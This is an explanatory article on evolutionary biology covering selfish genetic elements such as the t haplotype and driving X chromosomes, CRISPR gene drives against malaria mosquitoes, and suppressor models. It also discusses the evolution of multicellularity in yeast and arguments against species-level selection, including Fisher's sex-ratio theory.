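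The population won't necessarily shrink by 30%, because if most young die from crowding or hunger, fewer births may leave more food for the survivors. The gene spreads under the same condition either way.

A driving allele at fixation is also hard to detect. Every organism in the population has it, so breeding experiments within the population show normal inheritance, and there are no healthier organisms for comparison. Biologists have often found such alleles by accident, when they crossed two populations and the offspring were heterozygotes again. Presgraves and colleagues conclude that the known cases are probably unrepresentative because they are the easiest to see.

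### Why the t haplotype stays rare

The t haplotype hasn't spread to every mouse because it mainly harms mice with two copies. When it is rare, almost no mice have two copies. Male carriers pass it to 90% of their offspring and females to the usual half, so the number of copies grows about 1.4-fold each generation. As it becomes more common, more embryos inherit it from both parents and die.

*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) starts from an older model in which these two effects balance. If male carriers pass the t haplotype to 90% of their young, its frequency should settle at one third, with two thirds of adult mice carrying one copy. A third of all eggs and 60% of all sperm then carry it, so a fifth of all embryos receive two copies and die. Two thirds of the surviving embryos are carriers, as in the previous generation, so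 in the model selection keeps the population losing a fifth of its embryos every generation.

The t haplotype is rarer than this in wild mice. Surveys usually find a share between 5% and 15%, so about 10–30% of mice are carriers. To find out why, Manser and colleagues followed mice living freely in a barn near Zurich and sampled 2,177 pups between 2003 and 2008. The t haplotype became significantly rarer over that time, even though female carriers lived longer than other females.

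They attribute the decline to females that mate with more than one male. A male carrier disables nearly half of his own sperm, which matters little if he is the only mate but puts him at a disadvantage if his sperm must compete with another male's. In two earlier studies of such competition, carriers fathered only 17% and 22% of the young, although these figures come from just three and eight litters respectively. In the barn team's model, the lower sperm count alone reduced the proportion of carriers by only about a fifth, even if every female mated more than once. To reproduce the decline in their simulations, the team also had to assume that the carriers' remaining sperm were of poorer quality.

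This makes multiple mating a plausible explanation for the t haplotype's rarity in the barn, but other populations may be different. Some studies have found that carriers have smaller litters or survive less well, which would also keep the haplotype rare. Division into small groups would have the same effect, because the haplotype can die out in a small group by chance, but Manser and colleagues found no sign that this mattered in the barn.

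### Other selfish genetic elements

Drive also occurs in females. Female meiosis produces four cells, only one of which becomes an egg, so a chromosome can spread by getting into that cell more often than its partner does. In maize, a version of chromosome 10 called Ab10 moves faster than its partner towards the end of the dividing cell where the egg will form. When a plant with one copy of Ab10 is the female parent, about 70–83% of its offspring inherit it. Plants with two copies make fewer seeds and poorer pollen, and only about 6% of maize lines carry Ab10.

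On a sex chromosome, drive distorts the ratio of sons to daughters. Sperm with an X chromosome produce daughters and sperm with a Y produce sons, so a male whose X disables his Y sperm has only daughters, and all of them inherit that X. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, describe such an X in the North American fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. It has caused populations to die out in experiments, but in the wild its frequency peaks at about 30%, near the border between the United States and Mexico, and has hardly changed in 80 years. Price and colleagues find no good explanation for why it has not spread further or why genes that suppress it have not appeared. A driving X in a related fly has had a more typical history. It spread across much of Africa in two decades, and suppressor genes followed a few years later.

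Transposable elements, which copy or move themselves around the genome, can multiply without disabling any rival. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s. They make up 30–80% of the genome in many animals and plants, according to *Selfish genetic elements*. Most insertions do little harm, but some break important genes, and researchers have linked insertions to haemophilia and cancer. Some species also have B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that the organism doesn't need and that reach more than their share of offspring. The Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote in 1945 that they "need only be useful to themselves".

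Other conflicts arise because some genes pass through only one sex. Animals and most plants inherit their mitochondria only from the mother, so pollen from these plants doesn't transmit mitochondrial genes. In many plants that normally make both pollen and seeds, mitochondrial mutations have spread that stop pollen production and leave more resources for seeds. In animals, selection does almost nothing to remove a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males, because males don't pass it on. In the seventeenth century, a woman from France brought to Quebec a mitochondrial mutation that causes an eye disease, mostly in men, and it spread among her descendants.

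Nearly all of these elements depend on sex between unrelated organisms. In a strictly clonal species, every gene in a body goes to the same offspring. An element that harmed its carriers would stay in their line of descent, and lines without it would outbreed them. Sexual reproduction lets a harmful element move into new families.

### A gene drive in mosquitoes

Geneticists can now build such elements, called gene drives, which are pieces of DNA designed to spread through a population by biased inheritance. The best-tested one is meant to eliminate *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main mosquito carriers of malaria in Africa. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, inserted this drive into *doublesex*, a gene that directs the development of males and females.

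The inserted DNA encodes Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide molecule that leads Cas9 to one sequence in *doublesex*. In a mosquito with one copy of the drive, Cas9 cuts the ordinary *doublesex* gene in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. The cell then repairs the cut using the other chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome, so almost all the eggs or sperm carry it. In the experiments, male carriers passed the drive to 96% of their offspring and female carriers to 99%.

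The insertion damages only the part of *doublesex* that females need. Males with two copies are normal and fertile. Females with two copies develop partly male features, cannot bite and lay no eggs. Females with one copy are fertile, but they produced about half as many larvae as ordinary females.

The team stocked two cages with 300 ordinary females, 150 ordinary males and 150 males with one copy of the drive, so the drive initially made up 12.5% of all gene copies. In each generation they counted all the eggs and used 650 of them to start the next. The proportion of mosquitoes carrying the drive rose from 25% to about 69% in three generations. In one cage it reached 100% in generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other it stayed between 65% and 70% for several generations, reached 100% in generation 11, and the population collapsed in generation 12.

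Small cages are an easy environment because mates and food are always close. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, repeated the test in cages about 300 times the volume, with overlapping generations and enough space for males to form the swarms in which they mate. The drive eliminated all four populations that received it within 245 to 311 days, while the two control populations kept laying normally. Egg numbers fell clearly only after the drive made up more than 90% of gene copies, because full sterility requires two copies, so counting eggs alone would have given little warning of the collapse.

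### How a collapse can fail

An earlier drive by some of the same researchers, aimed at a different fertility gene, spread at first and then stopped. Cells sometimes repair a cut by rejoining the ends instead of copying the other chromosome, and lose or add a few letters of DNA in the process. If the guide molecule no longer recognises the altered sequence and the gene still works, the new allele resists the drive and keeps females fertile. Such an allele has a small advantage while the drive is rare and a much larger one when most other females are sterile. In the earlier experiment, resistant alleles were detectable by the second generation, and they blocked the drive completely.

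Kyrou and colleagues chose *doublesex* because its target sequence is almost identical across the mosquito species, which suggests that most changes to it are harmful. The sequence mutated in their cages, but no mutation they found left a working gene, and none spread. The large cages gave the same result. Among 765 wild mosquitoes from eight African countries, they found only one variant of the target, and the enzyme could still cut it in a test tube. They do not claim that resistance is impossible. A wild population has far more mosquitoes than a cage, so there are more chances for a rare mutation that resists the enzyme and keeps the gene working, and one such mutation could be enough for resistance to spread.

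The other obstacle is that wild mosquitoes live in partly separate populations. In a cage, all the mosquitoes can mate with one another, so the drive can reach every family before the population collapses. But if the drive wipes out one village's wild mosquitoes before any carriers have left, it disappears with them, and ordinary mosquitoes from elsewhere can recolonise the village. Carriers then have to bring the drive back, and the region may end up with a shifting patchwork of empty, infested and recovering places. How often this would happen depends on how far carriers travel and how quickly each local population collapses, which researchers cannot learn from cage experiments. Price and colleagues list population structure among the possible reasons why the driving X in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has stayed at stable frequencies for so long.

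### Self-limiting drives and the field

Regulators also worry about a drive that spreads without limit, since mosquitoes cross borders. Strampelli, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *A male-drive female-sterile system*, altered the *doublesex* design so that one copy is enough to make a female sterile. The enzyme is active throughout the body, and in females it also destroys the ordinary copy of the gene outside the egg-producing cells. Fifty such females mated with ordinary males laid no eggs, while the comparison group laid 3,969.

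The spread condition explains why this version limits itself. In a population of constant size, a male carrier leaves on average two surviving offspring, one son and one daughter. A daughter who inherits the drive is sterile, so even if he passed it to all his offspring, he would leave only one fertile carrier. In practice he leaves slightly fewer, so the drive dwindles unless people release more males. Repeated releases did eliminate caged populations, and the drive lasts much longer than a female-sterilising gene with ordinary inheritance, which loses half its copies every generation. But repeatedly breeding and releasing mosquitoes is expensive, especially across rural Africa.

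Nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa by late August 2026, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, and in November SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* still described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa". Target Malaria, an international research consortium, is the main project preparing for field tests. On 11 August 2025 it released a small number of genetically modified mosquitoes without gene drives in Burkina Faso, with permits from the national agencies and the agreement of local communities. A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the government ended the project.

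Target Malaria is still active in Uganda but currently plans no releases there. Duncan reports in *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* that researchers in Tanzania have modified mosquitoes to block the malaria parasite. They aim to combine this change with a drive, which would make the mosquitoes harmless without eliminating them. The UC Davis Vector Genetics Laboratory's *Launching a New Field Site* describes a University of California team's first visit, in March 2026, to a possible field site on Annobón, an island of Equatorial Guinea, where the team collected local mosquitoes. All the evidence that an engineered drive can destroy a population therefore still comes from cage experiments.

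## How does competition among genes produce cooperative organisms?

Most organisms see, digest and breed well, even though driving alleles and transposable elements are common. Each of these abilities depends on many genes working together, and Ågren and Patten note that genes cooperate so reliably that biologists usually take it for granted. This cooperation needs explaining because selection favours any allele that displaces its rivals, regardless of its effect on the rest of the genome.

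### Fair meiosis

Genes in a body cooperate largely because nearly all of them are passed on by the same process, fair meiosis. Each allele of a heterozygote has one chance in two of entering a given egg or sperm, whatever it does for the body. If one allele sharpens a mouse's hearing and another, on a different chromosome, helps the mouse digest seeds, the hearing allele competes with other versions of the same gene, not with the digestion allele. If better hearing gives the mouse 10% more offspring, the digestion allele also leaves 10% more copies on average, as does every other fairly inherited allele in that mouse. Biologists say that such genes share an interest, meaning only that the same outcomes increase the number of copies each gene leaves.

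Fair meiosis doesn't remove every conflict, because an organism also affects its relatives, and those relatives may not be equally likely to carry its maternal and paternal alleles. In Haig's example, if the young animal takes more from its mother, she may have fewer offspring later. Those offspring could inherit the same maternal alleles, but if she has a new mate, they won't inherit the young animal's father's alleles. A gene that increases the young animal's demands therefore does best if its paternal copy is more active than its maternal one. According to Ågren and Patten, a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants differ in activity depending on which parent they came from, and the evidence largely fits Haig's explanation.

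### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh explained why an allele that gains at the organism's expense tends to be suppressed. Such an allele reduces the number of copies that almost all the organism's other genes leave, so a mutation in any of those genes that silences it will tend to spread. A genome has thousands of genes in which such a mutation could occur. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority defeats a few members acting for themselves.

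Scott and West tested this argument with the model that gave the condition for a driving allele to spread. In it, the allele gains its advantage by distorting a trait of the organism, so they call it a trait distorter. A suppressor is an allele elsewhere in the genome that switches the distorter off.

Suppose the distorter has reached fixation and every organism loses a fraction *c*<sub>D</sub> of its offspring. An organism with the suppressor avoids this loss but loses a fraction *c*<sub>S</sub>, the cost of suppression, for example in energy. The suppressor is inherited fairly, so while it is rare its share is multiplied each generation by

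(1 − *c*<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>D</sub>).

This is greater than one when *c*<sub>S</sub> is less than *c*<sub>D</sub>, so a suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's offspring by less than the distortion it stops. In the earlier example, a driving allele left every organism with 30% fewer offspring. A suppressor that reduced offspring by only 1% would then become about 41% more common each generation (0.99/0.70 ≈ 1.41). Once the suppressor is common, the distorter no longer has a transmission advantage, but organisms that carry the distorter still have fewer offspring than those without it, because suppression reduces their fitness. The ordinary allele can therefore return, and in the model the distorter disappears.

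Scott and West illustrate the threshold with distorters of different strengths, *k*, for which the strength of drive is 0.87*k*. Suppression reduces the number of offspring by 15%, and distortion reduces it by a fraction 0.9*k*<sup>1.5</sup>. Suppressors spread when *k* is above about 0.30, the value at which the two reductions are equal.

| Strength of distorter, *k* | Offspring lost to distortion | Can the distorter spread? | Can a suppressor then spread? |
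|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | 8% | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 14.8% | Yes | No, but only just |
| 0.4 | 23% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 32% | No | – |

With these numbers, a distorter could permanently reduce organisms' offspring by almost 15%. Suppression protects organisms only from distorters that do more harm than suppression itself, so the argument depends on suppression doing little harm. Scott and West think this is usually the case. In one fruit fly species, a suppressor destroys the RNA made from a gene that distorts the sex ratio, and they expect this to do the fly almost no harm. If suppression reduced offspring by 1%, the threshold would fall to a *k* of about 0.05, and no lasting distorter could reduce offspring by more than 1%.

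Distorters also tend to evolve towards the threshold for suppression. A mutant that distorts more strongly replaces a weaker version if its extra transmission outweighs its extra harm. With the costs in the table, distortion would stop increasing at a *k* of about 0.30, almost exactly at the threshold. If suppression cost only 1%, the distorter would pass the threshold well before *k* reached 0.30.

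Suppressors take time to arise, and Scott and West also estimated how much distortion organisms suffer in the meantime. The amount depends on the fraction of genes that would gain from the distortion. For a bias towards daughters in humans, those are the genes on the X chromosomes and outside the nucleus, about 4% of a woman's genes. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over evolutionary time is about 4/96, or 4%, of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause.

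The best evidence comes from flies. Most species with a driving X have suppressors of it on the Y and on the non-sex chromosomes. Crosses between species can produce very uneven sex ratios because they separate distorters from the suppressors that had been hiding their effects. Suppressors of other sex-ratio distorters have gone from rare to universal in as few as five generations. But the rest of the genome does not always suppress a distorter. The driving X in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has no known suppressor.

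The model covers only elements that gain by changing a trait of the organism, which excludes the *t* haplotype and transposable elements. Harm to the organism is a disadvantage for these elements too, so selection on the whole genome favours reducing it. The model therefore helps explain why organisms have traits that benefit them, but it doesn't show that genomes are free of harmful elements. It also assumes that organisms already exist, so it doesn't explain how genes came to share a body, which they had to do before they could have a common interest in it.

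### Major transitions

Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into genomes, some cells came to live inside others, and cells that had lived alone formed bodies. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such events major transitions. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015), a transition produces a new kind of organism only when units that could once reproduce independently can now do so only as part of the group, and the group has so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as an organism in its own right.

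Many cooperative groups meet one condition or neither, as some of West and colleagues' examples show.

| Group | Do the members need one another to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Colony of social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime mould | No | No |
| Human society | No | No |

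A transition has two steps. First, units form a cooperative group. Being together must bring some benefit, as when a clump of algae is too big for a predator to swallow, and that benefit must reach the cooperators or their relatives. The group then becomes an organism as its members specialise, coordinate and lose the ability to live alone. Biologists understand the first step much better than the second, and West and colleagues found almost no research on why members lose abilities they once had.

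Cells can do more by specialising when the return from a task rises faster than the effort put into it. Suppose a pair of cells must swim and reproduce, each cell has one unit of effort, and the return from each task is the square of the effort a cell puts in. If both cells split their effort equally, each gets a quarter of a unit from each task, so the pair gets half a unit of swimming and half a unit of reproduction. If one only swims and the other only reproduces, the pair gets a whole unit of each. With diminishing returns, the generalists would do better. Some relatives of the alga *Volvox* have small cells that beat their tails to keep the colony afloat and large cells that reproduce. The small cells leave no descendants of their own, so selection can favour this division only if the large cells pass on the same alleles.

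### Starting from a single cell

A human body starts as one fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations all its cells carry the same alleles. Relatedness between them is 1, so Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. A liver cell that gives up its own reproduction loses nothing at the gene level if this helps the body produce more eggs or sperm.

Starting from a single cell also helps stop the spread of what biologists call cheats, which are cells that benefit from the work of others while contributing less. Suppose 10% of the cells in a population are cheats and groups form from ten cells at random. On average, a cheat is in a group where 81% of the members cooperate, and a cooperator is in one where 91% do. The cheat gets almost the same benefits and avoids the work, so cheating will usually spread. If each group grows from one cell instead, a cheat's group contains only cheats and does badly.

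The history of life fits this reasoning. In every lineage whose cells can no longer live alone, including animals, green plants, fungi and several groups of algae, the body forms from daughter cells that stay together after division. In slime moulds, by contrast, separate cells gather when food runs out and build a stalk topped with spores. The gathered cells are often close relatives, but West and colleagues point out that this way of forming groups has never produced a body whose cells permanently depend on it. They conclude that greater benefits from cooperation cannot make up for lower relatedness. Such benefits can make helping worthwhile, but they don't remove the conflict over who reproduces.

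### Cancer

The cells of a body start out alike but mutate as the body grows, so tumours can meet Lewontin's three conditions. A skin cell that divides when it should not may have descendants with further mutations that help them grow. Selection among cells then favours a trait that may kill the body.

A skin cancer's mutations, unlike a driving allele, do not get into eggs or sperm, so the cancer normally dies with its host and the next one must evolve anew. Selection among organisms also favours genes that restrain cell division. One of them, the retinoblastoma gene, is named after an eye cancer that children can develop when both copies fail in a cell of the retina. The gene is also connected with the origin of multicellular bodies. In an experiment described in *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier, 2026),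 biologists put the version from a simple multicellular alga into a single-celled relative, and its cells began to live in colonies.

These restraints are imperfect. Selection against cancer weakens with age, because an animal that dies old has usually already had most of its offspring. A few cancers can also spread from one animal to another. One dog tumour spreads as living cells during mating, and its cell line has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years. The tumour's genes no longer depend on any particular dog reproducing, so selection doesn't favour them for helping that dog reproduce, as it does the dog's own genes.

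### Partnerships between different species

Relatedness cannot explain every transition. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that lived inside another kind of cell, and the two partners had no recent common ancestor. Their reproductive interests align because they reach the next generation by the same route. A mitochondrion that can be passed on only through an animal's eggs will have more descendants if the animal has more daughters.

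This works best if the mitochondria in a cell are closely related to one another. Otherwise, a mitochondrion that multiplied faster but harmed the cell could displace the others before reaching the egg. Inheritance from one parent keeps two unrelated sets out of the same cell. Ågren and Patten recount a proposal by Hamilton and the biologist Laurence Hurst that separate sexes evolved for this reason, with one sex no longer passing on its mitochondria. Hurst and Hamilton cited as evidence that separate sexes occur in organisms whose cells fuse during sex, but not in those that exchange only nuclei. Inheritance from one parent also causes the conflict over males described earlier.

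When partners can move between hosts, their interests are less closely tied to the host's, and punishment can partly make up for this. Peas and other legumes house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and the plants give more resources to the bacteria that supply more. One species of squid uses glowing bacteria as camouflage and gets rid of those that don't glow. West and colleagues do not count either partnership as a major transition, because the hosts can still grow and reproduce without their bacteria.

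### Monogamy and policing in insect colonies

Ants, honeybees and termites live in colonies where most members help their mother or another breeder reproduce. In the simplest case, a daughter either has young of her own or helps her mother raise more. If her parents mate only with each other for life, she is as closely related to her full siblings, on average, as to her own offspring, with *r* = 1/2 for both. Boomsma (2009) points out in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* that relatedness then cancels out of Hamilton's rule, so any lasting advantage of helping, however small, is enough to favour it. If the mother has two mates who father equal numbers of young, average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8, and helping has to produce at least a third more young than the daughter gives up.

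This predicts that colonies with permanent helpers evolved from monogamous families. In *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues compared the mating habits of 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. In all eight lineages where such colonies evolved independently, the ancestral females mated with one male. Queens that mate with several males appeared only later.

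In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, the biologist E. O. Wilson objects that the study left out many lineages that never evolved such societies, and that multiple mating has explanations unrelated to kinship. He was right that these data can't show how much monogamy raises the chance of a transition, since many monogamous lineages may never have made one. But the data do count against the idea that close relatedness was only a consequence of colony life. If it had been, at least some of the eight lineages should have started with multiple mating.

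Relatedness within a colony also depends on how sex is determined. In bees, wasps and ants, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can often produce sons without mating. She is related to her own sons by 1/2 but to her brothers, the queen's sons, by only 1/4, so she gains by replacing a brother with a son. If the queen mated only once, a worker is also more closely related to her sisters' sons (3/8) than to her brothers, so relatedness gives her no reason to stop her sisters from laying.

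When a queen mates with several males, most of a worker's companions are her half-sisters, and she is related to their sons by only 1/8. If *n* males father equal shares of the workers, her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*). With more than two males, this is below her relatedness of 1/4 to the queen's sons, and selection can favour workers that destroy each other's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. West and colleagues report that policing in honeybees works so well that selection favours workers that don't try to lay at all. Monogamy was important for starting these societies, and multiple mating later helped to suppress the conflict that remained within them.

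Unresolved conflict harms *Melipona* bee colonies. Between 5% and 14% of the females compete to become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the surplus is wasted.

### Evolving clusters of yeast

Several laboratories have watched single-celled yeast become multicellular. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) started each new culture of brewer's yeast with the yeast that had sunk to the bottom of the last one. They expected this to favour clusters of cells, which sink faster than single cells. Physics Today's *Lab yeast makes evolutionary leap to multicellularity* (2011) reports that clusters had evolved in every culture within 60 days, or about 350 generations. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure with a dairy yeast whose ancestors diverged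 from those of brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. Clusters also evolved in all ten of its populations, after about 70 generations.

The clusters are called snowflakes because of their branching shape. In brewer's yeast, a single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* can produce them. Daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, and when a cluster gets too crowded, a branch snaps off and starts a new one. All the cells in that branch descend from the cell at its base. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* points out that each generation therefore starts from a single cell, without the yeast having to evolve any adaptation against cheating.

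In a much longer experiment that began in 2018, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues deleted *ACE2* and set up 15 yeast populations, five for each of three ways of using energy (*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, 2023). Every day they let the yeast grow and then transferred the fastest-sinking clusters. After 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, all five populations that lived without oxygen had clusters visible to the naked eye. Their average cluster had grown from about 100 cells to about 450,000. Clusters in the ten populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because oxygen does not penetrate far into a large cluster.

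Bozdag and colleagues checked whether the giants were many small clusters stuck together. They labelled cells from one evolved strain red or green and grew them together for five rounds. All 70 clusters they examined were a single colour, so each had grown from its own cells. The cells had become longer, which reduced crowding at first. The branches had also become entangled, which held a cluster together even when some links between cells broke.

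*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) follows ten of the populations to 1,000 days, about 5,000 generations. Yeast with doubled genomes became dominant in all ten within 50 days. Doubling makes cells larger and longer, which makes their clusters larger. Tong and colleagues also engineered yeast with doubled genomes and mixed them with ordinary snowflake yeast. The doubled type rose from 53% to 82% in three days of selection for sinking. On solid food, which favours small clusters, populations that began with ordinary genomes mostly kept them for about 500 generations. Bozdag reports on his website that the experiment has since passed 1,500 days.

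Size alone is a poor measure of how far a group has become an organism. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with yeast that forms groups when separate cells stick together. The sticky yeast reached visible size much more easily, but almost all of its fitness gain came from faster-growing cells, while the snowflakes gained mainly through traits of the cluster. The argument about single-cell starts predicts this difference.

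Outside cells can exploit even a cluster of related cells. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) mixed snowflake clusters of dairy yeast with single cells that grow faster and sink by attaching to the clusters. The single cells declined over 15 daily transfers, and declined faster in thinner cultures, where they met fewer clusters. The trend in dense cultures suggested that some would persist.

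### Are organisms a side effect?

An allele that helps cells stick together spreads if it leaves more copies, through its carriers, than rival alleles do, and a long series of such changes can produce a body. No allele spreads because it helps bring organisms into existence in general. Calling organisms a side effect of competition among genes is accurate if it means that selection has no foresight. But the phrase can also mean that bodies are by-products of selection for something else, as the sound of the heart is. Whether that is true varies from trait to trait.

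Clustering can begin as a by-product of a mutation that benefits individual cells. Ducrocq and colleagues grew single-celled yeast together with snowflake yeast, which forms clusters because of a mutation in *ACE2*. Over more than 100 generations without selection for sinking, neither outcompeted the other. But when both types lacked *CLN3*, a gene that helps resting cells start dividing again, the snowflakes rapidly took over. The *ACE2* mutation spread because of its effect on individual cells, not because of clustering. When the researchers broke snowflakes apart with sound waves, the separated cells still resumed growth sooner than the single-celled type, and yeast that formed clusters because of five other mutations had no advantage.

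Large snowflakes also depend on a flow of liquid that they have no known adaptation for producing. Diffusion alone should be too slow to feed the inner cells of a cluster much wider than a twentieth of a millimetre. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) found that clusters more than ten times this size keep growing at full speed. The cells use up sugar and release alcohol and carbon dioxide, which makes the surrounding liquid lighter. This liquid rises and draws fresh liquid in from the sides.

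In Bozdag and colleagues' experiment, the mutations that enlarged the clusters changed the shape of single cells, but they spread because larger clusters sank faster. When yeast that had evolved for 600 days was mixed with its ancestor, it rose from 52% to 99.9% of the population in three days under this selection. Large size is therefore an adaptation of the clusters by the definition used so far, not a by-product.

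Results like this support the multilevel theorists, who divide selection into a part within groups and a part between them. E. O. Wilson and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defend this approach as a foundation for the study of social life, including the major transitions. On their view, selection between groups of cells shaped bodies, just as selection between individual deer shaped the speed of deer. Their account identifies how fast whole clusters sank as the difference that mattered in the yeast tubes. Someone who recorded only that alleles for long cells had become more common would miss this.

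On the gene-centred account, selection between clusters could work because each cluster grew from one cell. This left little genetic variation within a cluster for selection to act on, and most differences lay between clusters. By the same reasoning, cooperation is likely to fail in cases such as a driving allele, a tumour, or slime-mould cells that gather from different places.

The two accounts therefore agree about the yeast, and neither supports calling its large clusters a mere side effect. The researchers chose what to select for in that experiment, so there is no doubt about what caused the clusters. The evidence about the ancestors of animals and plants is indirect, and much of it is that permanent bodies have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after dividing.

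## Why does selection not protect the species?

Until the 1960s, many biologists explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the species. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, in a popular book on aggression, observed that rivals of the same species often settle disputes with threats and ritual displays and seldom kill each other. He thought this restraint served to preserve the species. In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards applied similar reasoning to breeding. A population that eats its food faster than the food grows back will starve, and he proposed that animals avoid this by having fewer young than they could raise. He thought gatherings such as the evening flocks of starlings let animals gauge their numbers and adjust their breeding.

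Wynne-Edwards realised that this would take a special kind of selection, in which groups that bred without restraint ran out of food and died, and restrained groups replaced them. But in the meantime, unrestrained breeding can spread inside a restrained group. Suppose 90 pairs raise two young each and 10 unrestrained pairs raise three. The unrestrained pairs are 10% of the parents but produce 30 of the 210 young, or about 14%. If food then runs short and half of all the young starve, whoever their parents are, that share stays at 14%, because all the young share the food that the restrained pairs saved. Restraint can therefore last only if unrestrained groups die out often enough to make up for its losses within groups.

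The fights Lorenz described have a simpler explanation. An animal that backs down from a stronger rival often leaves more offspring over its lifetime than one that fights to the death.

According to the encyclopedia article *Group selection*, Maynard Smith and the ornithologist C. M. Perrins cast serious doubt on these ideas in 1964, as did Williams in 1966. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Williams gave examples of biologists writing as if the species had interests of its own. One had written that conspicuous colours mark the "less valuable" members of a species. Another had explained that male birds with several mates can live dangerously because "males need not be as numerous as females". Williams suspected that such writers were unconsciously comparing species to nations, which can make plans and want to survive, and that they also wished to find a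 moral order in nature. He concluded that there are "no mechanisms that function for the survival of the species".

*The Meaning of Death*, an article on why single-celled parasites sometimes destroy themselves, notes that biologists still explain cooperation by saying that it helps the species survive, decades after other biologists overturned this argument.

### Clutch size and fleet deer

Birds lay fewer eggs than they physically could. This seems to support Wynne-Edwards, but the English ornithologist David Lack had already offered another explanation. Parents can bring only so much food to the nest, so each extra chick lowers the others' chances of surviving. Suppose each chick has a 70% chance of surviving in a brood of three, and this falls by ten percentage points with each added chick. Three eggs then produce 2.1 survivors on average, five produce 2.5 and seven produce 2.1. Selection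 among individual pairs would favour laying five, and pairs that laid seven would leave fewer descendants even if food were plentiful for the population as a whole.

If Lack was right, parents given extra chicks should end up with no more survivors than before, whereas if Wynne-Edwards was right, they should be able to raise more, because they had been holding back. Perrins tested this with swifts, which usually have two or three chicks, by adding chicks to make broods of four. Fewer young survived from these nests than from broods of three.

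In many later experiments on other birds, parents raised somewhat larger broods than they normally have. The extra work can shorten the parents' lives or reduce their later broods, however, and selection acts on the total number of young over a lifetime, so a normal brood size that looks like restraint can produce more young overall. For example, a pair that lays four eggs this year and survives to lay four more may leave more young than a pair that exhausts itself on six.

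Williams summed up the point as the difference between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. In a herd of fleet deer, speed is an adaptation of each deer and not of the herd. A fleet herd would be organised for escape. Its fastest members might, for example, take some risk by hanging back to distract a wolf while the slower ones got away.

A herd might lose few animals to wolves whether its members protect themselves individually or work together, so a biologist can't tell which is happening from the benefit alone. Williams's rule was to treat a benefit to a group as the sum of what its members do for themselves, unless there is evidence of coordinated teamwork or of self-sacrifice that helps the group. A beehive and a family of nesting birds meet this standard, but a swarm of moths around a lamp does not. Stable group characteristics are not enough, since a pound of peanuts also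 has a precise average weight.

The rule leaves open whether groups ever have adaptations. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, Sober and Wilson say they disagree with Williams about group selection. But in ProSocial World's *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, D. S. Wilson accepts Williams's starting point that selection depends on relative fitness, and that traits giving an individual an advantage over its neighbours are often bad for the group, the species or the ecosystem. The dispute is about how often special conditions change this result.

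### Why there are so many males

The sex ratio is a cleaner test than clutch size, because the interests of the individual and the population clearly differ and are easy to calculate. In many species one male can fertilise many females, so a population with few males could grow faster. Yet most species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers. R. A. Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930.

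Suppose a population has 100 breeding females and 20 breeding males, which together produce 400 offspring. Each offspring has one mother and one father, so the females average 4 offspring each and the males average 20. A parent of these adults therefore gains an average of 20 grandchildren from a son and 4 from a daughter, so an allele that makes its carriers produce more sons will spread. As it spreads, males become more common and each has a smaller share of the offspring. In the table, the number of females stays at 100 and the number of offspring at 400.

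| Breeding males | Offspring per female | Offspring per male | Which young bring more grandchildren? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20 | Sons |
| 50 | 4 | 8 | Sons |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 125 | 4 | 3.2 | Daughters |

The advantage of having sons disappears when the sexes are equally common, and if males become the majority, parents of daughters have more grandchildren on average. With *F* females, *M* males and *N* offspring, females average *N*/*F* offspring each and males average *N*/*M*, which are equal only when *F* = *M*.

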